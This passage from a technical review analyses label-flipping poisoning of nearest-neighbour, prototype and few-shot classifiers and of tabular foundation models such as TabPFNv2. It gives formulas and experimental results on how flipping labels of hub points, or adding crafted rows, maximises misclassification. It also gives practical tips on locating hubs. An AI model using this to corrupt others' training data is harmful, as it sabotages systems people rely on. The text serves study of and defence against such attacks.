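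Weighting neighbours by distance can restore the centre's influence. If a neighbour at distance d has weight 1/d, the two vertices together have 1.41 times the centre's weight and still outvote it. With 1/d² the vote is tied, and with any higher power of 1/d the centre decides all 20 predictions, as it did at k = 1.

### Spending a budget of flips

The same counting limits the effect of a set of flips. Suppose the attacker flips m points whose average k-occurrence is N. These flips change at most mN votes. If every neighbourhood is unanimous, changing a prediction requires changing at least (k + 1)/2 votes, so the attack changes at most 2mN/(k + 1) predictions. When every point has the average k-occurrence, N equals k and the limit is less than two predictions per flip. To exceed that when neighbourhoods are unanimous, the attacker must flip hubs. Flipping points with ten times the average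 k-occurrence raises the limit tenfold.

A factor of two also appears in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (2021), which describes an attack on a model that represents each cluster by one labelled centre. Flipping just over half of a cluster's labels changes its centre's label, so the model mislabels the entire cluster. Errors on the training data can therefore rise by about twice the number of flips.

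Choosing the best set of flips is harder than ranking points, because a flip's value depends on the others. A common shortcut is to choose flips greedily. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes an attack on linear classifiers that repeatedly flips whichever label most increases the error on a validation set, given the flips already made. On the cross-polytope at k = 3, this procedure would have no basis for choosing its first flip, since no single flip changes any prediction. Ranking points by k-occurrence would at least pick the centre, but it ignores whether the chosen points appear together in enough neighbour lists to change predictions.

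*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm with a proven guarantee for flipping labels against a two-class k-nearest-neighbour vote. The algorithm cuts the space at random into cells that are large where the data are sparse and small where they are dense. With probability at least 1 − ε, a given point is in the same cell as all its k nearest neighbours, so flips in other cells can't affect its prediction. The algorithm tries every possible set of flips within each cell, then works out how best to divide the m allowed flips among the cells. Only points separated from some of their neighbours can make the attack less effective than the best possible one, so on average it causes at most εn fewer wrong predictions, where n is the number of points.

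The running time grows only linearly with n, but doubly exponentially with the number of features and with k/ε. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound on a cell's width contains a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, so a single cell could hold any real dataset and the algorithm would have to try every set of flips in it. The paper reports no experiments. The algorithm's guarantee is also weakest in high dimensions, so it is not a practical replacement for hub flipping there. Newer work studies the same budgeted problem for other models. One example is *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), in which the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm and may change only labels.

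### The share of wrong votes

The average effect of favouring hubs is easier to calculate than the best attack. Let the attacker flip each point x_i independently with probability

p_i = p × N_k(x_i)/k.

Since k-occurrences average k, these probabilities average p. Flipping x_i spoils N_k(x_i) of the kn votes cast when every point takes a turn as the query. If all votes were right beforehand, the expected share of wrong votes is

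(1/kn) × (the sum of N_k(x_i) × p_i) = p × (the mean of N_k²)/k² = p(1 + CV²).

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the k-occurrences divided by their mean. The last step holds because the mean of the squared k-occurrences equals k² plus their variance. Flipping labels uniformly at random at the same rate spoils a share p of the votes, so favouring hubs multiplies the spoiled share by 1 + CV².

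Even data without hubs give a small gain. If every point's neighbours were chosen at random, the variance of the k-occurrences would be about k, so 1 + CV² would be 1.2 for k = 5. If instead a tenth of the points fill half of all the places in neighbour lists, these hubs have a k-occurrence of 25 each and the other points average 2.8. If those other points all have the same k-occurrence, 1 + CV² is 2.8, so a mean flip rate of 10 per cent spoils about 28 per cent of the votes.

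The formula holds only while no p_i exceeds 1, that is, while no k-occurrence exceeds k/p. At a flip rate of 30 per cent and k = 5, the limit is a k-occurrence of 16. In the 100-dimensional normal data described earlier, where hubs appear in several hundred lists, the formula fails once the flip rate reaches about 1 or 2 per cent. Above that rate, the attacker can't raise the largest hubs' flip probabilities and has to use the remaining flips on less popular points.

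An attacker who knows the k-occurrences can flip the labels of the most popular points. The share of wrong votes is then the share of list places that those points hold, which is half in the example. The Python package *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) computes the Robin Hood index, which is the share of list places that would have to move from popular points to unpopular ones to make all k-occurrences equal. If the attacker flips every point with an above-average k-occurrence, the share of wrong votes equals the share of points flipped plus this index. In the example, that is 10 per cent plus 40 per cent, or 50 per cent.

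### From wrong votes to wrong predictions

A majority vote suppresses scattered errors. With two classes, k = 5 and independent votes that are each wrong with probability v, the prediction is wrong when at least three votes are:

10v³(1 − v)² + 5v⁴(1 − v) + v⁵.

If 10 per cent of votes are wrong, 0.9 per cent of predictions are wrong. If 30 per cent of votes are wrong, 16.3 per cent of predictions are, so three times as many wrong votes cause 19 times as many wrong predictions. In the example where a tenth of the points are hubs, favouring hubs raises the share of wrong votes from 10 to 28 per cent and the share of wrong predictions from 0.9 to about 13.5 per cent. Flipping the labels of all the hubs makes half of the votes wrong and, by this formula, half of the predictions.

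The assumption of independence can fail even if the attacker flips each label independently, because some queries may have mostly hubs among their neighbours and others hardly any. In the extreme case, half of the queries would have only hubs as neighbours and the other half would have no hubs. The share of wrong votes would still be 28 per cent, but about 25 per cent of predictions would be wrong instead of 13.5 per cent.

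Queries near a class border already have split votes, so fewer flips overturn them. Some flips there also correct a wrong vote. With more than two classes, wrong votes may be divided among several labels, so the right label can win with only two of five votes.

Sharing a hub also makes the errors on different queries correlated. This does not change the expected number of errors, but it makes the number vary more between attacks, because one flip can weaken hundreds of predictions at once or leave them all unaffected.

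### Hubs that mislead without an attack

Some hubs cause errors even when no labels have been flipped. Radovanović and colleagues measured the share of bad occurrences in 50 datasets, with k = 10, and found that it ranged from 1.4 per cent for pen-written digits to 80 per cent for measurements of abalone shells in 29 classes. This share was almost uncorrelated with hubness, measured by skewness (rank correlation −0.08), but strongly correlated with how often two points in the same cluster belonged to different classes (0.85).

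Dimension affected which points were responsible for the mismatches. In datasets with a higher intrinsic dimension, a point's bad count tended to follow its total count more closely. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.10 in a set of digits with 64 features and 0.79 in the film reviews. Hubness seems to concentrate mismatches on a few points without increasing the total number of mismatches.

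These bad hubs lower the accuracy of the plain vote. When Radovanović and colleagues gave points with many bad occurrences less weight, accuracy rose on the six datasets they show. But for support vector machines, which fit an explicit border between classes, removing the points with the most bad occurrences from the training data hurt accuracy more than removing random points. Such points often lie near the border and help to locate it. They are also poor targets for a label flip in a two-class nearest-neighbour vote, because many of the votes the flip changes were already wrong.

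A few hubs can ruin a classifier. *Hubness-aware kNN Classification of High-dimensional Data in Presence of Label Noise* (Tomašev and Buza, 2015) describes a set of 2,731 images in three classes, with each image represented by counts of 1,000 types of local detail. A file error had left a few images with all counts at zero, and five of these became enormous hubs. A kNN vote with k = 5 was right only 21 per cent of the time, worse than always choosing the most common class.

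The empty images became hubs because the Manhattan distance adds up the differences between counts. Every normal image had the same total count, so each was equally far from an empty one. Two normal images with few details in common were almost twice that distance apart, so the empty images ranked as closer neighbours of nearly every image. Five hubs are enough to fill all five places in a query's list of neighbours, and their labels then determine the prediction. The problem came from the features, but an attacker who found such a group of hubs could control the predictions by flipping only a few labels.

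### Noise aimed at hubs

Tomašev and Buza then measured what happens when wrong labels fall mainly on hubs. For their hubness-proportional label noise, they drew a fixed number of distinct points, with chances proportional to k-occurrence, and gave each a random wrong label. Fixing the number avoids flip probabilities above 1. They compared this with uniform noise, where every point is equally likely to be mislabelled, and changed 30 per cent of the labels in both cases. At that rate, a point with ten times the average k-occurrence has less than a 5 per cent chance of keeping its label under hubness-proportional noise.

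The tests used five neighbours (k = 5) and cross-validation on 55 datasets. The image datasets came from ImageNet, the general tables from the public UCI archive, and the time series from the public UCR archive. The artificial datasets had overlapping Gaussian classes and 100 features, and were designed to be difficult for nearest-neighbour methods.

| Data | Datasets | Original labels | 30% uniform noise | 30% hubness-proportional noise |
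|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 20.2% | 29.5% | 56.2% |
| Gaussian classes | 10 | 37.4% | 44.0% | 66.2% |
| UCI tables | 15 | 15.5% | 25.6% | 34.7% |
| UCR time series | 15 | 8.9% | 17.7% | 27.1% |

Aiming the noise at hubs roughly quadrupled the added error on the images and Gaussian classes, which had strong hubness, and doubled it on the other two groups, which had low to medium hubness.

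The simple voting model predicts some of these results closely. Three of the image sets, with three, four and five classes respectively, each had an error rate of 0.1 per cent with the original labels. If 30 per cent of votes are wrong, independently of one another and spread evenly over the other classes, and ties are broken at random, the model predicts error rates of 11.3, 9.0 and 7.6 per cent. Tomašev and Buza measured 11.8, 9.6 and 7.7 per cent under uniform noise.

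Hubness-proportional noise raised the error on the same sets to 38, 37 and 34 per cent. In the model, an error of 38 per cent with three classes corresponds to about half of the votes being wrong, although only 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. On another three-class image set, accuracy fell from 84.5 to 33.5 per cent, about the accuracy of random guessing.

Results for individual datasets varied much more than the averages suggest. The next table lists some of the UCI results with the skewness that Radovanović and colleagues measured for the same datasets at k = 10.

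| Dataset | Skewness | Error, original labels | Error, uniform noise | Error, hubness-proportional noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.13 | 3.5% | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| Glass | 0.15 | 32.0% | 38.6% | 40.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.60 | 34.5% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Sonar | 1.35 | 19.1% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Ionosphere | 1.72 | 15.7% | 24.1% | 54.7% |
| Gisette | 1.97 | 3.8% | 20.2% | 50.4% |

When skewness is close to zero, flipping hub labels does barely more damage than flipping labels at random. For ionosphere and gisette, which have two classes each, flipping hub labels makes the classifier no better than a coin toss. Sonar has fairly high skewness, but targeting its hubs has no visible effect. Across all 15 UCI datasets, the rank correlation between skewness and the extra error from targeting hubs is about 0.5, so skewness is a useful warning sign but doesn't reliably predict the damage.

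Raising k reduces the effect of uniform noise, because scattered errors average out over more votes. With two classes and 30 per cent of votes wrong, the model's error falls from 16.3 per cent at k = 5 to 2.6 per cent at k = 21. If half of the votes are wrong, no value of k helps. On four image sets, Tomašev and Buza found that accuracy under uniform noise improved as k rose from 1 to 20. Accuracy under hubness-proportional noise was much lower over the whole range, and they concluded that the plain vote would need even larger neighbourhoods to compensate. Large neighbourhoods also cause errors when a class is rare, because they extend past its few members into other classes.

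Other kinds of classifier trained on the same noisy labels were mostly unaffected by where the noise fell. On the image sets, a support vector machine had an average error of 15.0 per cent with the original labels, 19.7 with uniform noise and 20.0 with hubness-proportional noise. A decision tree's average error rose much more, from 26.7 per cent to 42.2 with uniform noise and 42.5 with hubness-proportional noise. The extra error from mislabelled hubs therefore came from the way the nearest-neighbour vote uses labels. Voting rules that ignore a neighbour's own label and use the classes of the points that have had it as a neighbour also lost far less accuracy.

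### Finding the hubs

Hubness-proportional noise is milder than a deliberate attack on the most popular points. Tomašev and Buza considered that worst case unlikely because it would require complete information about the data and the system, but approximate information may be enough. They point out that an attacker could find hubs in a sample of similar data, or repeatedly query a system that shows its nearest matches and count which items appear most often. An attacker could also cluster the data, because hubs tend to lie near cluster centres.

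Sometimes an attacker can find likely hubs from an even simpler clue. Tomašev and Buza simulated an attack on 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam. They compared messages by their shared four-character sequences, giving rarer sequences more weight. Hubness was strong, with a skewness of about 8.7 at k = 1, and the hubs tended to be messages with a low total weight, which were mostly short. The simulated attacker therefore chose messages by their total weight, without calculating any neighbours.

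The experiment used 70 per cent of the messages as the context and the rest as queries, and changed between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels. Flipping labels at random, but favouring low-weight messages, produced nearly as many mismatched neighbours as hubness-proportional noise. Flipping the labels of the messages with the lowest weights produced far more than any other method. The comparison counts mismatched neighbours, not wrong predictions, so some of that difference could disappear when the neighbours vote. An attacker could estimate these weights from any similar collection of messages.

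### Adding a hub where there was none

An attacker who can add rows doesn't have to search for a hub. At k = 1, a new row with the attacker's label determines the prediction for any target that is closer to that row than to its current nearest neighbour. The row therefore succeeds anywhere inside a certain ball around the target, and the best position is inside as many targets' balls as possible. For larger k, Vartanian and colleagues define the ball by the target's distance to the neighbour that the attacker has to displace, and put several copies of the row at the same spot.

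Their proof of NP-hardness starts from a problem known to be hard, finding the largest set of nodes in a network with no two directly linked, and turns it into a problem about balls. For a network of d nodes, the proof places one ball for each node and d identical balls for each link in d-dimensional space. The balls for two linked nodes and the ball for their link overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. There are so many link balls that the best position lies in all of them, so it can't lie in the balls of two linked nodes. The node balls that contain it therefore identify the largest set. This construction needs as many features as the network has nodes. When the number of features, d, is small and fixed, an older method by Yves Crama, Pierre Hansen and Brigitte Jaumard finds the best position in about n^(d+1) steps.

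Vartanian and colleagues' own search starts with single balls, then looks for overlapping pairs, triples and larger groups. It skips any group that contains a smaller group known not to overlap, and it can stop at any time and return the best position so far. To place several rows, the attack repeats this search greedily, taking account of the rows already added. If each search finds the best position, the attack captures at least (1 − 1/e)/⌈k/2⌉ as many targets as the best possible attack. This guarantee is 63 per cent at k = 1 but only 21 per cent at k = 5, because capturing one target may require several copies.

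Vartanian and colleagues tried principal component analysis as a defence on their two real datasets, with k = 1, because their attack on random points had worked better with more features. Reducing the handwritten digits from 784 features to 32 cut the attack's success by 26 per cent when the attacker added one row and by 12 per cent when the attacker added 20. The error without an attack rose only from 10.2 to 10.3 per cent. Reducing the motion-sensor data from 561 features to 32 cut the attack's success by only 8 to 11 per cent and raised the error without an attack from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent. With 8 features, the error without an attack was above 20 per cent on both datasets.

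They tested this defence only against added rows. It may work less well against flipped labels, because the hubs already in a dataset tend to remain until the number of components falls below the data's intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues warn that going below that point can remove information the classifier may need.

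## Prototype classifiers: averages dilute a central point, exemplars amplify it

The class-mean rule uses a point's label only to decide which average the point enters, so a hub gains no extra influence from being close to many queries.

Suppose class A has n_A points with mean μ_A, class B has n_B points with mean μ_B, and an attacker flips a point x from A to B. The means become

new μ_A = μ_A + (μ_A − x)/(n_A − 1)

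new μ_B = μ_B + (x − μ_B)/(n_B + 1).

A's mean moves away from x and B's mean moves towards it. If x lies exactly at A's mean, A's mean doesn't move.

### A hundred points on each side

Suppose classes A and B each have 100 points on a line, with means 0 and 10, so the border between them is the midpoint, 5. Flipping one point's label from A to B has the following effect.

| Position of the flipped point | New mean of A | New mean of B | New border |
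|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.05 | 9.85 | 4.95 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 9.90 | 4.95 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 9.95 | 4.95 |

The position of x almost cancels out, because whatever x adds to one mean it takes from the other. With n points per class and a distance D between the means, flipping any point's label moves the border by about D/(2n), so an attacker gains no advantage by choosing a central point.

The direction of the flips matters more. Flipping 25 points at 0 from A to B moves the border to 4. If the attacker instead flips the most central 15 per cent of both classes, A's mean rises to about 1.5 and B's falls to about 8.5, but the border stays at 5 and no prediction changes. In a nearest-neighbour vote, flipping 15 per cent of the labels could spoil half of the votes or more if those points were strong hubs.

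The average of randomly chosen points is also near their class mean, so flipping central points has roughly the same effect as flipping random ones. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) studied random flips for a closely related two-class rule, which scores a query by its dot product with the difference between the two class means, each weighted by its class's share of the data. If every label flips with the same probability ρ below one half, this difference is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ and keeps its direction, so with enough data no prediction changes. Standard linear methods such as logistic regression lack this guarantee, and van Rooyen and colleagues cite a constructed dataset on which any nonzero rate of random flips can make such methods no better than guessing.

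All of this assumes fixed features. The tabular foundation model TabICLv2 predicts from class means of learned representations, and it still lost 3.3 points when Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of central rows.

### Unequal classes and tilted borders

When the classes differ in size, the position of the flipped point no longer cancels out. Suppose A still has 100 points but B has only 10. A point that moves from A to B then has nine times as much leverage on B's mean as on A's. Flipping a point at 0 moves the border from 5 to 4.55, and flipping one at −5 moves it to 4.34. The best target is now on the side of A farthest from B, and the central point is only a middling target.

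Relabelling a point from the small class can even enlarge that class's region. If a B point at 15 gets the label A, B's mean drops to 9.44 and the border moves down to 4.80.

Random flips also shift the border when the classes are unequal. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) give an example in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. Two Gaussian classes hold 90 and 10 per cent of the data, with means at −1 and 1 along one axis and a standard deviation of 1. After 30 per cent of all labels flip at random, only about a fifth of the points labelled as the small class belong to it. Their formula puts the mean of the points labelled as the small class at −0.59 and the mean of those labelled as the large class at −0.91. The border midway between the two means therefore moves from 0 to −0.75, and the error rises from 16 to about 36 per cent.

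Cannings and colleagues analysed linear discriminant analysis, which also uses class means but corrects for class sizes and for the shape of the spread. Its border stays parallel to the ideal one at any flip rate below one half, but when the classes are unequal, it ends up in the right place only for one distance between the means. In the example, their formula gives a long-run error of about 8.6 per cent, compared with a best possible error of 7.0 per cent.

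The k-nearest-neighbour vote does reach the best possible error in this setting, provided k grows suitably with the data. The theorem allows the label-flip rate to vary by location, as long as the rates for the two classes add up to less than 1 everywhere. An attacker who flips the label of every point near a centre breaks this condition there.

In more than one dimension, flipping labels can also tilt the border. Let the means of A and B be (0, 0) and (10, 0), again with 100 points per class. Flipping five A points at (0, 0) moves the border from x = 5 to x = 4.76 and leaves it vertical. Flipping five A points at (0, 30) instead moves the means to (0, −1.58) and (9.52, 1.43), which tilts the border by more than 17 degrees. At height 20, the border is then at x = −1.6 instead of x = 5, so many A queries at that height get the label B.

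Flipping one label tilts the decision boundary roughly in proportion to the point's distance from the line through the two means. Outlying points are therefore often better targets than hubs against a class-mean rule, especially if they all lie in the same direction. The difference shrinks in high dimensions, where even the strongest hubs are far from the mean.

### One label for a whole cell

Exemplar rules do the opposite. Each exemplar has a cell, the region closer to it than to any other exemplar, and every query in that cell gets the exemplar's label.

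*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) describes Peter Hart's condensed nearest-neighbour algorithm of 1968. The algorithm starts a store with one random point and checks the others in random order. If a point's label differs from that of the nearest stored point, the algorithm adds it to the store. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. The store is then consistent, which *An upper bound on prototype set size for condensed nearest neighbor* (2013) defines as reproducing the label of every point in the training set. This includes wrong labels, so a point deep inside its class whose label has been flipped normally enters the store, because all its neighbours have a different label.

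A faster version, described in *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics* (2019), starts from the class centroids. In each round, for each stored point, it usually adds the closest misclassified point. A flipped point near the centre of its true class is therefore likely to be added in the first round.

Discarding other points can enlarge a stored point's cell but never shrink it. If condensing reduces 1,000 points to 50, the average share of queries decided by each stored point rises from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. A flipped point may decide less than 2 per cent, because consistency requires the algorithm to store the correctly labelled neighbours that the flipped point would otherwise mislabel.

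The cross-polytope from the previous section shows how harmful this can be. Its 21 points all have the same label, so storing one point is enough. Flipping an outer point's label before condensing raises the minimum to two, that point and the centre. Flipping the centre's label instead raises the minimum to all 21, because the centre is the nearest neighbour of every outer point and would mislabel any that the algorithm left out. Condensing then removes nothing, and queries whose ten coordinates all lie between −½ and ½ still get the wrong label.

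The effect of flipping a label also depends on when the attacker does it. A class medoid is the member of a class with the smallest total distance to the other members. If an attacker flips its label before the software chooses the medoids, the next most central point becomes the medoid and very little changes. If the attacker flips it afterwards in a two-class system with one medoid per class, both medoids carry the same label and every query gets that label.

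Some exemplar rules don't rely on the exemplar's own label. *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces* (2019) introduced OptiNet, which spreads its exemplars over the data at a minimum spacing and gives each one the majority label of the context points in its cell. In a cell with 21 unanimous points, it takes 11 flips to change the cell's label, so flipping only the central point has no effect. OptiNet is also universally consistent in every separable metric space, including infinite-dimensional ones where the k-nearest-neighbour rule can fail. A variant in *On Error and Compression Rates for Prototype Rules* (2022) counts only the labels of the k points nearest to the exemplar. With two classes and k = 5, three flips are enough to relabel a cell, however many points or queries it contains.

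### Hubs among few-shot prototypes

Few-shot classifiers learn new classes from a few labelled examples, often one or five per class. These examples, called the support set, serve as the context. With one example per class, the class mean is that example, so the class-mean rule and the exemplar rule are the same. With five points per class on the line above, flipping the label of one point at 0 moves the border from 5 to 4.17, about 17 times as far as with 100 points per class.

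Hubness affects few-shot classifiers even when all the labels are right. In *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning*, Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured it on 12,000 test images from miniImageNet, a standard benchmark, and found a skewness of 3.26 at k = 5 in the embeddings of a small pretrained network. They traced part of the problem to network layers that produce only non-negative features, which makes the vectors of different classes point in similar directions.

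Their remedy shifts and scales each vector so that its components have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts all vectors on a sphere. This reduced the skewness to 2.41. Accuracy in five-class tasks rose from 49.9 to 52.8 per cent with one example per class, but only from 69.5 to 70.2 per cent with five. Across their main experiments, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points with one example and by 0.2 to 2.5 with five.

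Averaging probably explains much of that difference. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, a third of the variance in squared distance came from how central a stored point was. For an average of K random points, that share falls to 1/(1 + 2K), or one eleventh for K = 5. This ignores differences between class centres, but it suggests that prototypes built from several examples are much less likely to become hubs. Fei and colleagues report skewness for individual images, so their result applies most directly to tasks with one example per class.

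In *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, Trosten and colleagues (2023) also reduced hubness and improved accuracy by embedding the data on a sphere. They worked on transductive classifiers, which process all of a task's queries together.

Other results are less favourable to such corrections. *Contrastive Object Detection Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021) found that the normalisation of Fei and colleagues, applied with fixed class prototypes, hindered training and did not improve detection. *Closing the Modality Gap in Zero-Shot HAR* (2026), on recognising activities from motion sensors, found that the skewness never exceeded 1 with one prototype per class. Correcting for hubs brought marginal gains on a poorly aligned encoder and sometimes lowered accuracy. *Query-aware Hub Prototype Learning for Few-Shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that hubs are useful when they attract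 queries of their own class, and builds its prototypes from them. Such a design could make hub labels more important again.

Flipping the label of a hub prototype does limited extra damage in these tasks. A common test has five classes with 15 queries each. If each class has one example, flipping one label leaves its class without a prototype, so every query from that class that was classified correctly becomes wrong. That is at most 15 of the 75 queries, whether or not the prototype was a hub. Most of the harm a hub prototype does comes before the flip, when it attracts queries from other classes and misclassifies them. After the flip, the attracted queries that belong to the class named by the new label become right.

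### Wrong labels in the support set

In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) measured how wrong support labels affect accuracy. In five-class tasks from miniImageNet, they replaced some of each class's examples with random images from the other four classes. The table below gives each rule's accuracy with five examples per class. All the rules used the same frozen network.

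| Rule | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| Class means, wrong images removed | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% |
| Matching network (softmax attention vote) | 62.2% | 56.2% | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 55.9% | 47.3% | 38.7% | 29.2% |

A calculation predicts the last row. If the rule is right with probability a, a share ρ of labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other four classes, the rule's new accuracy should be (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)/4. This gives 46.9, 38.0 and 29.0 per cent, all within one percentage point of the measurements.

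Averaging protects against wrong labels only when they are few. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, the class means lost 5.8 points of accuracy and the nearest-neighbour rule lost 8.6. At 40 per cent the losses were almost equal, and at 60 per cent the class means lost more, though they remained more accurate throughout. Part of their lead probably comes from the network, which Liang and colleagues had trained for class means.

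A wrong image did less damage when classes had more examples. With one wrong image per class, the class means scored 13.8 points lower at three examples per class, 5.8 lower at five and 1.9 lower at ten. Removing the wrong image from classes of three still left the score 5.7 points below that of three correct examples, so more than half of the drop came from the misleading label and the rest from losing a good example.

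Wrong labels also did more harm when they shifted the class mean in the same direction. With ten examples per class and 40 per cent of them wrong, class-mean accuracy was 59.5 per cent when the wrong images in a class came from several other classes, but 52.7 per cent when they all came from one. The difference was less than a point for the nearest-neighbour rule, since it copies a single label and has no average to shift.

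Liang and colleagues chose which images to mislabel at random, so their results don't show whether mislabelling the most central examples does more harm than mislabelling others. The formulas for class means give little reason to expect that it would. An attacker may also leave the labels alone and alter the support images, as in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022).

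Such small support sets are hard to repair. *RNNP* (2020) refines the prototypes and corrected many wrong labels in its sample tasks. But when Liang and colleagues tested it with five examples and 40 per cent wrong labels, accuracy rose only from 51.4 to 51.6 per cent. Their own method, a transformer trained to give suspicious examples less weight, reached 56.7 per cent.

Stronger pretrained networks haven't removed the problem. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to tasks with ten examples per class. Accuracy fell sharply as they replaced more of the examples with images from unrelated classes. Giving less weight to doubtful images and image regions improved six existing methods by 2.7 to 6.6 points on a larger benchmark with the same kind of contamination.

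A single atypical image matters less in a larger support set, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that with 16 images per class, such images individually have little effect on the mean. But wrong labels still shift the mean if their share stays constant as the set grows. In *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025), prototypes averaged from randomly chosen web images became less accurate as the share of mislabelled images rose. Prototypes averaged only from the images that best matched the class's text were as accurate with 20 per cent of the images mislabelled as with none.

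## Tabular foundation models as learned nearest-neighbour rules

Tabular foundation models take the context labels as input and compute new row representations for every table. The few-shot classifiers in the previous section use a frozen network that never receives the support set's labels, so flipping a label leaves their features unchanged.

A user supplies labelled rows, called the context, and one or more query rows. The network processes them together in a single pass, without changing its parameters, and outputs a probability for each possible label of each query. Everything specific to the task therefore comes from the context. When Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels of ten datasets, accuracy fell from 87 to 50 per cent for TabPFNv2 and from 89 to 50 per cent for TabICLv2.

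The models acquire this ability through pretraining, mostly on artificial tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the procedure for the TabPFN family. The developers define a prior, a recipe for generating random datasets, for example from random causal models. They then repeatedly draw a dataset, withhold the labels of some rows and train the network to predict them from the other rows. An ideal network would output the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all the data-generating rules in the prior, weighted by their prior probability and by how well they explain the context. This objective does not explicitly involve neighbours, so researchers have to examine the trained models to find out whether they behave like nearest-neighbour rules.

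### Three ways to lay out a table

Biloš and colleagues examined three transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention layers. One of them, TabPFNv2, represents each table cell as a separate vector. Each of its 12 blocks applies attention among the cells in each column, then among the cells in each row. The model also makes three differently scaled copies of the features, so a context of 1,000 rows with 20 features, plus one query, becomes 60,060 vectors.

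Mitra also works cell by cell, but it makes no copies and stores each row's label in a separate slot, which gives 21,021 vectors for the same table. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector, so its 12 main blocks apply attention to only 1,001 vectors.

TabPFNv2 has about 7 million parameters, Mitra 76 million and TabICLv2 28 million, but they are almost equally accurate. On 49 classification datasets with 150 to 2,000 rows, TabPFNv2 labelled 85.4 per cent of queries correctly, Mitra 86.0 and TabICLv2 86.4. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gave the same label to 93 per cent of queries.

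Biloš and colleagues then looked for each model's readout, the rule that turns its internal representations into a prediction. They applied simple candidate rules to the representations or attention weights and compared the results with the model's output. To count as a good match, a rule's predictions had to have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's probabilities, come within 3 percentage points of its accuracy, and agree closely with it on individual labels. The match also had to survive interventions inside the network.

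### A vote at layer 9

The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 9 is the tenth of TabPFNv2's 12 blocks. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the representations was 47 per cent at layer 8 and 78 per cent at layer 9. Attention across rows is also most concentrated at layer 9. Its average entropy, which measures how widely the weight is spread, is 1.76 there and 3.13 at layer 0. If these values use natural logarithms, they correspond to equal weight on about 6 rows at layer 9 and 23 at layer 0.

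Biloš and colleagues also report an average maximum weight of 0.925 at layer 9. If a single row typically held that much weight, the entropy would be below 1 for tables of this size. The figure is therefore probably a maximum over several heads or queries. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.)

The candidate rule is the softmax attention vote from the first section, weighted by the attention at layer 9, averaged over its six heads. Its label scores had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's own probabilities. The vote was right for 80.4 per cent of queries, compared with 85.4 per cent for the full model.

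To test whether the model depends on this attention, Biloš and colleagues replaced it with equal weights for all context rows. On what appears to be a panel of ten datasets, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent, about what a classifier achieves by always choosing the most common class. So the model needs the attention pattern at layer 9. But disabling the small feed-forward network in any one of the 12 blocks also reduced accuracy on the same panel, to about 42 per cent, so the model's accuracy can't depend on layer 9 alone.

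No single head determines the vote. Disabling the most important one lowered the score by an average of 3.9 points on ten datasets. The heads' votes can also differ. On a diabetes dataset, the votes of three heads had correlations above 0.97 with the model's output, while another head's vote had a correlation of −0.40. A row with a large weight in one head may therefore have little effect on the average.

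A similar vote at layer 9 also gave the best match for Mitra. It was right for 81.5 per cent of queries, against 86.0 for the full model, and its correlation with the model's probabilities was again 0.89. Biloš and colleagues consider this match less exact because the gap of 4.5 points exceeds their limit of 3. TabPFNv2's gap over all 49 datasets is slightly larger, at 5 points, but it shrinks to about 2 on problems with fewer classes. For TabPFNv2, 40 of the 49 datasets met the standard. The researchers suggest that Mitra's remaining gap comes from its attention across columns, which mixes labels and features before the vote.

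### The network's own measure of similarity

These votes differ from a classical nearest-neighbour rule in how they measure closeness. Biloš and colleagues tested how well different distances predict TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9. Distance between raw features explained about 22 per cent of the variance, and distance between layer-8 representations about 48 per cent. Four measures combined explained 60 per cent. The results varied widely between datasets, from 5 to 79 per cent for the layer-8 distance.

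*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) draws a similar contrast between attention and classical kernel weights. The classical weights depend only on distances between features, while attention learns from labels which differences matter. In a tabular foundation model, pretraining sets the parameters of the similarity measure, and the context labels then help shape the representations it compares. For example, two columns with the same spread count equally in a raw Euclidean distance even if only one is related to the label, but the network can largely ignore the unrelated column.

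Euclidean distance between the learned representations isn't a good substitute for the attention weights. A five-neighbour vote on the raw features matched TabPFNv2's label for 81 per cent of queries, but the same vote on the model's final representations matched it for only 56 per cent. One likely reason is that attention compares learned projections of the representations, which can discard directions that Euclidean distance counts in full.

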